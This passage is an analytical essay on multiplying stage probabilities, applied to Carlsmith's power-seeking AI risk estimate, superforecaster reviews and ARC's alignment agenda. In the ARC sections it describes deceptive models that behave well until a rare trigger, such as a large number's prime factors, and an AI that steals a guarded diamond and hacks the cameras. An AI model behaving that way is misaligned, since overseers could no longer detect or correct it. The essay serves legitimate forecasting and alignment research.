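Staged estimates have erred in both directions, so this evidence doesn't establish that they are generally too low. Apollo's estimate of success was too low because its analysts padded their failure rates to be safe, and the Shuttle's was too high because its managers had a programme to defend. When a funder receives a staged estimate of an agenda, it therefore helps to know who chose the component numbers and whether that person would be more embarrassed by an estimate that was too high or too low. The experiments give a reason to expect direct estimates of conjunctions to be too high, but that doesn't make a particular staged estimate right.

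Rockets are also a poor model for research. An engineer can test a valve a thousand times, and even a new spacecraft has parts that resemble older ones, but the reviewer of the deception agenda has no failure rate for the kind of theorems it needs. Drug development is a closer model, since companies can count how many candidates pass each phase of trials. Forecasters have also made staged estimates of AI catastrophe. But neither is a record of how alignment agendas turned out when every part had to work.

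One of the Shuttle lessons does apply to research agendas, which also have near misses. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis showing that the near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk than the official estimate. Similarly, if a reading tool works on small networks only after repeated rescues by its inventors, a reviewer can lower the estimate for the largest networks without waiting for the tool to fail on them.

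Staged estimation could be tested quickly on ordinary questions. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes that four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, either splitting it into stages or using some other method, chosen at random. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. If 70 staged estimates averaged 3% and seven of the events happened, that would be strong evidence of bias, because seven or more would happen less than 1% of the time if the estimates were accurate and independent. The same test on research agendas would need dozens of them, each with a staged estimate recorded at the start and an agreed result at the end, and the forecasters might wait a decade or more to find out how accurate they were.

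## The charge tested on staged estimates of AI catastrophe

Forecasters have made detailed staged estimates of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Several people assigned probabilities to the same list of premises, and some also estimated the overall probability, so we can check whether the product of their premise probabilities differs from their overall estimate in the way Yudkowsky predicts.

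### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented estimate comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans (65%).
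2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

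The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

Carlsmith expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He cites Yudkowsky, lists much the same three errors, and concedes that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for that. But he also warns that a short list of premises, or a direct estimate, can hide how many things have to happen.

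As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The geometric mean of the premise probabilities fell from 61% with six premises to 36% with three. Someone who gave every premise a middling number out of habit would have kept the mean near 61% and reached about 23%. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because Carlsmith was trying to keep his numbers consistent and was used to the six-premise version.

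The total is also very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives only the new total. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh would be enough to reach 10%. The 65% figures would become 74%, the 80% figure 91%, and the 40% figures 46%.

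### Which side needs everything to go right

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps end up with an estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

That coincidence is weak evidence, since most single-digit percentages lie between 1.6% and 12.5%. Soares's own numbers are more interesting. He gave the three premises of the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the longer list would give him a lower answer, and his six numbers for it multiply to 69%. Using the longer list lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the effect.

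An eight-point effect is too small to explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares gave premise 3 a 90% chance and premise 5 a 95% chance, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. Those two disagreements alone change the total by a factor of more than five, and they are about AI and society rather than how to estimate.

Soares also objects to the choice of outcome. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument positively, giving the chance that things go well at each stage, and arrives at a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this is the same calculation, because any one good stage is enough to avoid catastrophe. He wanted a list of things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive. He gives three as an example: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival,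 though Soares says they aren't his real numbers.

Anyone who accepted both lists would assign a 5% chance to catastrophe and a 22.5% chance to survival, leaving 72.5% unaccounted for, so at least one list must be wrong. Writing a list for each side is a good way to expose a bias, though it doesn't show which list to correct.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy version of the problem. If the chance of survival were 20% whenever at least one condition failed, and certain otherwise, the total would rise from 22.5% to 38%. (Soares's list has the same weakness as Carlsmith's own, since both leave out other routes.)

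Carlsmith also rejected any general rule against long lists. Some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that a lottery winner will be struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thought the skill was in choosing stages that reflect the number of separate requirements. If one factor links several premises, he would make that factor a premise itself. For AI, his candidates included a very fast rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in the world's response, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general.

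Soares objected to premise 5, arguing that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a world that reached the first point would probably reach the second. Carlsmith partly agreed, saying he had been thinking of revising the premise to reflect that correlation. Doubling the premise's probability to 80% would raise the total to 10.3%. Soares's objection is much better than the comparison with 1 in 2ⁿ, because he identifies a specific stage and explains why the earlier events should change its probability.

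Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a related complaint. He wanted to ask how humanity could reach a position where catastrophe had become very unlikely, much as players of a strategy board game look for positions from which they are likely to win. He thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one dangerous group of AI systems and forget that *every* developer has to avoid deploying dangerous systems. Lifland's own estimates came to a 30% chance of catastrophe.

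Carlsmith answered that a list of requirements for a good future would have to cover misuse of AI, disappointing outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI, all outside the scope of his report. He agreed that it was important to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that the report could have stressed this more. Lifland replied that a future can be safe from catastrophe without being ideal, so the list need not be that broad.

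Lifland's point about the number of developers is strong, but correlation affects it too. If each of ten developers has a 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous deployment, the chance that all ten do is 60% if they are independent. If all ten depend on the same safety method, it could be close to 95%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster as if they were independent therefore risks underestimating the chance of survival, just as doing the same with the steps to catastrophe risks underestimating the chance of catastrophe.

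### The superforecasters' two answers

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The organisers classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Open Philanthropy funded the work.

In an added survey question about the multiple-stage fallacy, forecasters reported whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final forecasts in May 2023.

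| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 13.5% | 5% |
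| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the column** | 5.1% | 69% | 30% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Overall figure given** | 5% | above 77% | 30% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the May 2023 column, people with excellent forecasting records appear to commit the fallacy. Their overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

But those six medians can come from six different people, so their product may not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. The forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so their median is 18%, more than four times as high.

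The first round shows how unreliable the comparison is. In September 2022, unlike in May, the product of the medians was higher than the overall median, at 0.9% against 0.3%. Twenty of the forecasters gave a number for every premise, and the median of their twenty products was about 0.14%. Taking medians before multiplying had made the answer about six times higher, so the fivefold gap in May could easily have had the same cause.

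Comparing each person's product with that person's own overall figure avoids this problem. In the first round, the two figures roughly agreed for most of the superforecasters. The exceptions were one forecaster who gave 5% overall against a product of 0.007%, and another who gave 15% against 0.4%. Both forecasters' overall figures exactly matched their numbers for premise 5, so they may have been answering a different question.

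Carlsmith also published a table of estimates from twelve earlier reviewers, including Soares and Lifland. Nine of them gave a probability for each of the six premises. For eight of the nine, the overall figure matches the product of the six apart from rounding, even though those overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to 30%. The ninth, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the overall risk at 65%, although his premise probabilities multiply to about 44%.

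The eight matches don't show that staged estimates agree with direct ones, because the reviewers probably got their overall figures by multiplying their estimates for the premises. In a proper test, they would have given an overall figure before seeing the premises. Kokotajlo's 65% looks more like a separate judgement. In his review, he raised the multiple-stage fallacy and argued for giving some weight to more pessimistic people, so the extra 21 points could come from either, or from catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

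None of this would reconcile the superforecasters with Carlsmith. They gave the first three premises *higher* probabilities than he did. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. That is a factor of about fifty, and most of it comes from premise 5. (Some of the rest comes from premise 6, which is partly an ethical question about what would make such a future bad.)

### A blogger's five stages

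Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, which he called a terrible risk to be running. He gave five ways for humanity to escape:

- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
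- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe;
- a 70% chance that better alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't;
- a 60% chance that near misses lead people to shut the AI down if those methods fail too;
- a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity even then.

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 is 2.6%.

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier escapes. He thought Silver's forecast was different, since a Trump who had passed three stages was very likely to pass the rest, whereas humanity would still have a decent chance if AI were misaligned. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

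Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful, but replies that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make a number conditional enough. The blogger had defended his uncertainty by taking "the outside view on each step", judging each by what usually happens in similar cases. Harms objects that a late stage assumes a very particular world where several specific things have already gone wrong, and a general sense of uncertainty is no guide to that world. His example of giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year for a century was aimed at this habit.

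Harms's objection applies most clearly to the third stage. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, one likely explanation is that alignment is hard, which would also make the better methods less likely to work. If no method aligns the AI, that might also be evidence that its developers were careless, and so less likely to heed a near miss. Lowering the third stage from 70% to 40%, and the fourth from 60% to 40%, would raise the risk from 2.6% to 7.8%. Whether those cuts are right depends on how much of the difficulty the methods share. The blogger could answer that researchers will work much harder on alignment once they have seen ordinary training fail.

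Harms also says the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to kill, or one rogue system among many safe ones. The blogger had separately given misuse an 8% chance, about three times his 2.6% estimate for misalignment. The 2.6% could still be right for misalignment, but anyone who read it as the total risk from AI would be badly misled.

### Replacing each number with a range

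The estimates above use one number per premise, although the people giving them were often very unsure. Bates tried to include that uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's list. For this version, Bates assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately misuse.

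Before any modelling, the survey's average direct estimate of catastrophe was 23.2%, and the product of the average answers for each stage was 18.7%. Among the 14 people who described themselves as fully or marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The staged figures were lower, as Yudkowsky predicts, by roughly a fifth in the whole survey and a quarter in the expert group. These differences are modest, however, and multiplying averages raises the same problem as multiplying medians.

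Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew an answer to each question from a separately chosen random respondent and multiplied the answers together. Bates borrowed this method from work on why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

Drawing the answers separately treats the premises as independent, so it pairs one person's optimism about alignment with another person's pessimism about containing AI. Suppose one respondent gives 90% for all six premises and another gives 10% for all six. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.0001%, which average 27%. Drawing each answer at random from either respondent gives an average product of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. This is the same error as multiplying marginals when components share a cause, except that here the premises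 share an unknown fact, which is whose answers are right.

Shuffling the answers also discards the correlation between them, and running more simulations can't restore it. When the draws are independent, the average of the simulated products approaches the product of the simple averages for each stage. In the survey, that average was about 9.6%. When the essay's author kept each respondent's answers together, it was about 17.3%. Some missing answers make the comparison less exact, but the author accepted that ignoring correlation might have roughly halved the result, even though the correlations between answers had looked modest.

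The 1.6% headline figure is lower still because the essay averages its simulations using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than a simple average does. There are arguments for combining different people's forecasts that way, but someone who is unsure which of several risk levels they face should use the simple average when deciding what to do. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 31%, the chance of disaster is 16%, while the geometric mean of the odds would give about 6%. So the essay's claim that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3% could be true even if the overall risk were several times higher.

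### Estimating a success instead of a disaster

A conjunctive research agenda is more like Soares's list for survival than Carlsmith's list for catastrophe. Soares objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, when survival is the one that does. That objection is no reason to raise the estimate for an agenda that really needs all five of its components, so a pessimist can think that 5% is too low for catastrophe and that 3% is about right for the agenda. The concerns about shared causes and middling numbers apply to any list, including the agenda's. Omitted routes matter less for an agenda, because other people's solutions don't count towards its success, whereas a catastrophe counts however it happens.

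People's reactions also affect the correlation between stages. In Carlsmith's argument, a trillion dollars of damage is evidence that AI has become very powerful, but it would also alarm people into resisting. Soares doubts they would resist effectively, and points to how little the world did after the coronavirus to prevent another pandemic. Carlsmith expects a severe enough accident to produce bans and international coordination. The same event could therefore raise or lower the chance of the next stage.

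Almost everyone involved in a research agenda wants the next stage to succeed, and an early success attracts money and talent. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a chief executive with a detailed plan for a company. The steps are correlated because the chief executive chose them and can push them through, so the plan is more likely to succeed than it looks. A research team's stages may be correlated for the same reason, although a team that picks its own stages also has reasons to make them look easier than they are.

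AI systems now make estimates of this kind too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The question was whether the rate of infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7%, citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements" that began with the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. But these viruses are not necessarily 200 separate stages. Each might need its own vaccine, but cleaner indoor air, which the system also looked into, could reduce the spread of many of them at once. The 7% is also not quite the project's own chance of success, since infections could halve for unrelated reasons.

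## A worked case: the Alignment Research Center's agenda

ARC has published a list of the parts its research agenda needs, and people who have worked there have estimated the agenda's chance of success at from about 0% to 20%. None of them has published a probability for each part, so we have no staged estimate to check. But much of their disagreement is about how the parts depend on one another, which any staged estimate would have to get right.

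### What ARC wants to estimate

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The obvious method, running the model on many inputs and counting the catastrophes, can miss rare ones. If developers can run the model only 10,000 times and see no catastrophe, the true rate could be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. A deceptive model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity would also pass the test.

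ARC hopes to get the estimate by analysing the model's internal workings instead. In a toy example from its *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, and the analysis shows that they are independent. The catastrophe rate is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Finding that rate by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

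This is the independence shortcut again, and it can give the wrong answer when the properties are correlated. In *Low Probability Estimation*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, multiplying gives a rate of 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be careless about truth. If a tenth of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the rate would be 1 in 50,000, about 2.5 million times higher. That correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, so nobody can reliably find it by studying the model.

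ARC measures its progress against a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its average output over all inputs, with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some algorithm can estimate this average at least as accurately, in about the same time, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC calls such an algorithm mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word. The algorithm may also use an explanation of the network's structure, as long as the explanation isn't much bigger than the network itself. Nobody expects people to be able to read these explanations.

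An algorithm that only matched sampling wouldn't be good enough to catch very rare catastrophes. ARC expects that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because training creates a lot of structure that the algorithm can exploit. A reviewer who scored "matches sampling" as a component would need to allow for the chance that this expectation is wrong.

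### Four ingredients and an optional fifth

Winer's 2026 account for ARC lists what the plan needs and how far each part has got:

1. Mechanistic estimators for a wide range of networks. ARC has one that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when their weights are random.
2. Tools that spot structure as training adds it to a network, and turn it into advice for the estimators. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.
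3. A way to deal with real-world data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC has spent very little time on this, but within a few months it went from having no approach to having a series of well-defined technical questions.
4. Something to align the model to, in the form of a mathematical function that scores its outputs. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test ideas for it for years.
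5. Optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

The estimator for random networks starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their means, variances and correlations, and uses the weights to estimate the same statistics after each layer in turn. The mean at the last layer is the final estimate. Tracking more statistics makes the estimate more accurate but slower to compute.

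Trained networks are much harder. By the end of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on one narrow case, a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer, but hadn't solved it. In a reply under *Returning to ARC*, ARC concedes that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks as fully as it wants to. Its next big milestone is a collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has 432 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest AI models.

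The first two ingredients depend on each other, because an estimator for trained networks needs advice about their structure, and the advice is useful only if an estimator can work with it. Both also assume what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that if a network does something surprising, it does so for a reason that somebody could write down fairly briefly. Matolcsi doubts this even within mathematics. One difficult case is the Hadamard conjecture, about square grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but when Matolcsi was at ARC, the researchers there couldn't find any simple argument for it.

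The second ingredient may also require an AI company to agree to train a new model from scratch, a condition that Winer doesn't list. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If training could scramble a network like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the training from the start. Matolcsi points out that an AI company might no longer be training models from scratch by the time ARC's method is ready. The company would then have to start again with a new model, and a reviewer would need to estimate the chance that it agrees.

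Calling the fifth ingredient optional is also a judgement. Winer says that anomaly detection, if it worked, might help with the fourth ingredient by distinguishing good outcomes from ones where somebody has hacked the cameras. The plan can succeed without anomaly detection, but the fourth ingredient may then be less likely to work.

The list has also changed over time. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier post, divided the plan into three steps: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour fits its explanation. ARC considered the second step the natural candidate for the main technical risk and expected significant progress on the other two within six months. The third step is essentially anomaly detection, which, according to Winer, still has no precise statement.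 Anyone who gave that step a high probability because it looked easy would have been too optimistic.

### From about 0% to 20%

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left after becoming very sceptical of the agenda. According to Matolcsi, colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of succeeding. Matolcsi gives it about 0%. (ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections to its plans.)

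Christiano's more recent estimate of about 10% is the chance that three conditions all hold, which he lists in *Returning to ARC*. ARC must be able to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, the methods must work on models trained on real-world data, and the explanations must produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. These conditions correspond roughly to Winer's first three ingredients and leave out the fourth, something to align to. A reviewer who multiplied probabilities for all four would therefore be estimating a more demanding outcome than Christiano was.

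His less-than-even odds on finding explanations only partly explain that 10%. If there were a 40% chance that good explanations exist and are tractable to find, everything else, including finishing before superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete, would need a 25% chance of working out for the total to be 10%.

### The obstacles behind the 0%

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model has learned from data and that have no further explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American political history. No analysis of GPT-2 will uncover those reasons, so ARC's method has to treat the pattern as a brute fact. But the method mustn't treat "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way, because a deceptive model would also fit that description. Matolcsi knew of no way to distinguish the patterns that the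 method should accept as brute facts from those it shouldn't, and thought the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

The problem of brute facts also affected other parts of the plan. Matolcsi noticed that when the team couldn't resolve a hard question, it often put it off until somebody had worked out how to handle these facts. If nobody did, several parts of the plan would fail together.

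Other objections are about what an explanation may take for granted:

- A model that searches the web succeeds partly because of what is on the web, which nobody can read off its weights.
- People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there. ARC's method will probably need explanations like this too. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the explanation for why the cameras still show the diamond is that the AI is competent and wants them to. That would be equally true if the AI had stolen the diamond and hacked the cameras.
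- A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Test inputs would almost never include them, so the estimated chance of a catastrophe would be astronomically small, and training to reduce it would do nothing. *Low Probability Estimation* says that ARC acknowledges this problem and has no proposed solution.

ARC's early results didn't make its agenda look more likely to succeed. One of its methods for estimating rare events, based loosely on assuming independence, did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

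*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes another problem, false alarms. Suppose the AI learned to guard the diamond in a world without nanobots, and one day it shoots down a swarm that is carrying the diamond away. The diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether it is safe "for the usual reason". This objection mattered more in 2025, when anomaly detection was one of ARC's two main intended uses for its explanations. Winer now lists anomaly detection as optional.

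A long list of obstacles doesn't by itself justify an estimate near zero. If ARC has a 70% chance of overcoming each of six obstacles, given that it has overcome the earlier ones, it still has a 12% chance of overcoming them all. To get to about 0%, Matolcsi must think that at least one part is close to impossible, or that several are very unlikely to work. The posts suggest both. Matolcsi compares ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York.

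Matolcsi admits that 0% might sound overconfident. But Matolcsi thought that with stakes this high, even a small probability would be a reason to go back and work at ARC, and didn't want to base that decision on a number chosen only to avoid sounding overconfident.

An estimate of "about 0%" is the opposite of the middling numbers that Yudkowsky complains about. Matolcsi is right that modesty isn't evidence, but a probability's inconvenient consequences aren't evidence against it either. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.5% can say so and still refuse to base their career on tiny chances of enormous benefits. "About 0%" could also mean either 0.01% or 1%, and that hundredfold difference matters to a funder.

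### A smaller goal

In 2025 an ARC researcher replied that the strongest argument for the agenda didn't depend on the full plan. The researcher argued that a formal theory of explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, whether or not estimating the chance of catastrophe or detecting anomalies worked. The researcher agreed that brute facts, false alarms and vanishingly small estimates were serious problems.

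Matolcsi answered that even this goal needed a way to deal with brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher largely agreed, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real-world data. The only exception they had found was estimating the chance of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, and it didn't seem very compelling.

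The smaller goal needs fewer components, but it still needs the one that worried Matolcsi most. Its chance of success is at least as high as the full plan's, because the full plan includes it, but both may fail for the same reason. Matolcsi also saw a decent chance that the research would produce some neat technique along the way, a benefit that doesn't depend on the full plan succeeding.

### How the plan changed in 2026

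The researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2026, after returning to ARC, thought the position had improved. In 2025 ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts. That was alarming because "the model tells the truth" might then be treated the same way. ARC now aims to explain *everything* about a purely computational system, such as a chess-playing network facing a known opponent. Brute facts would come only from data about the outside world, and ARC would learn them separately, preferring simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack". The method should therefore avoid accepting "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

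According to the reply, this does make the agenda look much more ambitious, but the difficulty has moved to the earlier steps, and the later ones now look a lot more plausible.

That is a claim about conditional probabilities. Let E be success at explaining networks in purely computational settings, and R be success at everything that comes after. Then:

P(the plan works) = P(E) × P(R given E)

According to the reply, P(R given E) has gone up, but that doesn't mean the total has. If the new plan lowered P(E) from 40% to 20% and raised P(R given E) from 32% to 64%, the total would still be 12.8%. This may be why Christiano's 10% in 2026 is no higher than the 10–20% that Matolcsi heard at ARC before the change, although the estimates come from different people and may not be for exactly the same outcome. In this example, the new plan would still have the advantage that more of the failures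 would come at the first step, where ARC would find out sooner.

The reply also says that if ARC fails, it will probably fail at explaining networks in well-defined computational settings too. This is weak evidence about the later steps, because if the first step is hard enough, both an optimist and a pessimist about the later steps would expect ARC to fail there. With P(E) at 20% and P(R given E) at 64%, the first step fails in about 92% of the cases where the agenda fails. If P(R given E) is only 5%, the figure is still 81%.

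Different results would test each of the two numbers. Explaining the tiny trained networks, or a network that evaluates chess positions, would raise P(E). Winer says good toy examples of turning structure into advice would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the agenda fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

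None of this would test P(R given E) directly. To do that, ARC needs a network that has learned from real data and that it can already explain. ARC could then test whether the method can separate facts about the data from the workings of the network without accepting the network's good behaviour as a fact. The 2026 reply says ARC could try this quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

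Winer gives a very simple example where the method already works. If the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, ARC can estimate the average from samples and calculate the network's expected output from the curve. This is more accurate than running the same samples through the network. But it relies on knowing in advance what kind of pattern the data follow, which ARC doesn't know for real data.

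Matolcsi's remarks support part of the claim. Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and hopeful that it could handle real data. So both sides expect success at the first step to raise the chances of the later ones. Matolcsi hasn't said how much the new plan changes the estimate, and responded to the 2026 reply by saying it was no longer possible to engage with the details from outside ARC.

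### Putting numbers on the ingredients

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the estimates could arise. The first two ingredients share a column because explaining trained networks requires both.

| Assumption | Estimators and structure tools | Real data, given those | Something to align to, given the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent ingredients at 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
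| Hard start, easier finish | 20% | 80% | 80% | 12.8% |
| Hard start, real data nearly impossible | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Start nearly impossible | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0.6% |

If the last two columns are both 80%, the start must have a 16–31% chance of success for the total to be 10–20%. If they are both 50%, the start must have at least a 40% chance, which is hard to believe when nobody has yet completed that step for a network with 432 parameters. The estimates Matolcsi heard at ARC therefore make most sense if the later steps are likely to succeed once the first does.

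An estimate near zero is easier to reach, because one very low probability is enough. Matolcsi could reach one by doubting the start, the real data or both. For instance, multiplying 2%, 20% and 50% gives 0.2%.

Someone could also accept the second row and still get close to zero by multiplying marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones. Suppose ARC has a 5% chance of learning to handle real data if it can't explain trained networks. The marginal probability for real data is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. Suppose also that the third ingredient, something to align to, has a 5% chance unless both earlier ones work. Its marginal probability is 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.05, or 17%. Multiplying 20%, 20% and 17% gives about 0.7%, a nineteenth of the correct total. A reviewer assessing each ingredient separately in 2026 might well give numbers like these, because the later ingredients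 look unpromising without the earlier ones.

People can reach almost the same total from different beliefs. Four independent ingredients at 60% give 13%, close to the total in the second row. But if ARC managed to explain trained networks, someone who had given those four estimates would raise the total to 36%, while someone who believed the second row would raise it to 64%. Asking both in advance for their estimates given that success would reveal the disagreement.

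All of this depends on the high conditional probabilities being right, and so far only people at ARC have given reasons for them. For the fourth ingredient, Winer suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they can be used to train a model either to defer to its user's later judgement or to follow its best guess at what an idealised version of the user would want. Winer adds that ARC hasn't done the work to find out how. ARC's earlier optimism about anomaly detection is a reason to lower the 80% figures.

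### What AI mathematicians could speed up

AI systems became much better at mathematics in 2026, which could make several ingredients more likely to succeed at once. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to lead that effort. He doesn't say which ingredients would benefit most, but Winer's descriptions give some indication.

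The estimators look best suited to AI help. Each type of network is a separate problem, so many people or AI systems can work in parallel, and ARC can check an answer with a proof or by comparing it with results from sampling. The questions about real data are now fairly precise too, although Winer says they still need too much background for ARC to hand them to outsiders.

Turning structure into advice is less certain. An AI could work through many toy examples, but ARC doesn't yet know what form the advice should take. A system that proves precisely stated conjectures can do little for anomaly detection until somebody states a precise conjecture about it. The fourth ingredient may gain least, because it requires proving things and also deciding what people want from AI. Christiano worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance.

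How much AI would help depends on which steps are hardest. If it raised the first step's chance of success from 20% to 40%, the total in the table's second row would rise from 12.8% to 25.6%. In the third row, where real data are nearly impossible to handle, the total would rise only from 0.5% to 1%.

AI that speeds up ARC's proofs may also speed up the research that leads to superhuman AI, leaving ARC less time. Christiano was already expecting AI help when he gave his 10%, so a reviewer who raises that figure to account for AI mathematicians may be counting the same help twice.

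## How researchers and funders score such agendas, and how to do it better

Funders of alignment research must compare agendas like ARC's with many other proposals, often within weeks. Their published accounts of these choices mostly cover criteria, milestones and sums of money. Drug companies, by contrast, routinely multiply the success rates of successive stages, and can do so without assuming the stages are independent.

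### What alignment funders publish

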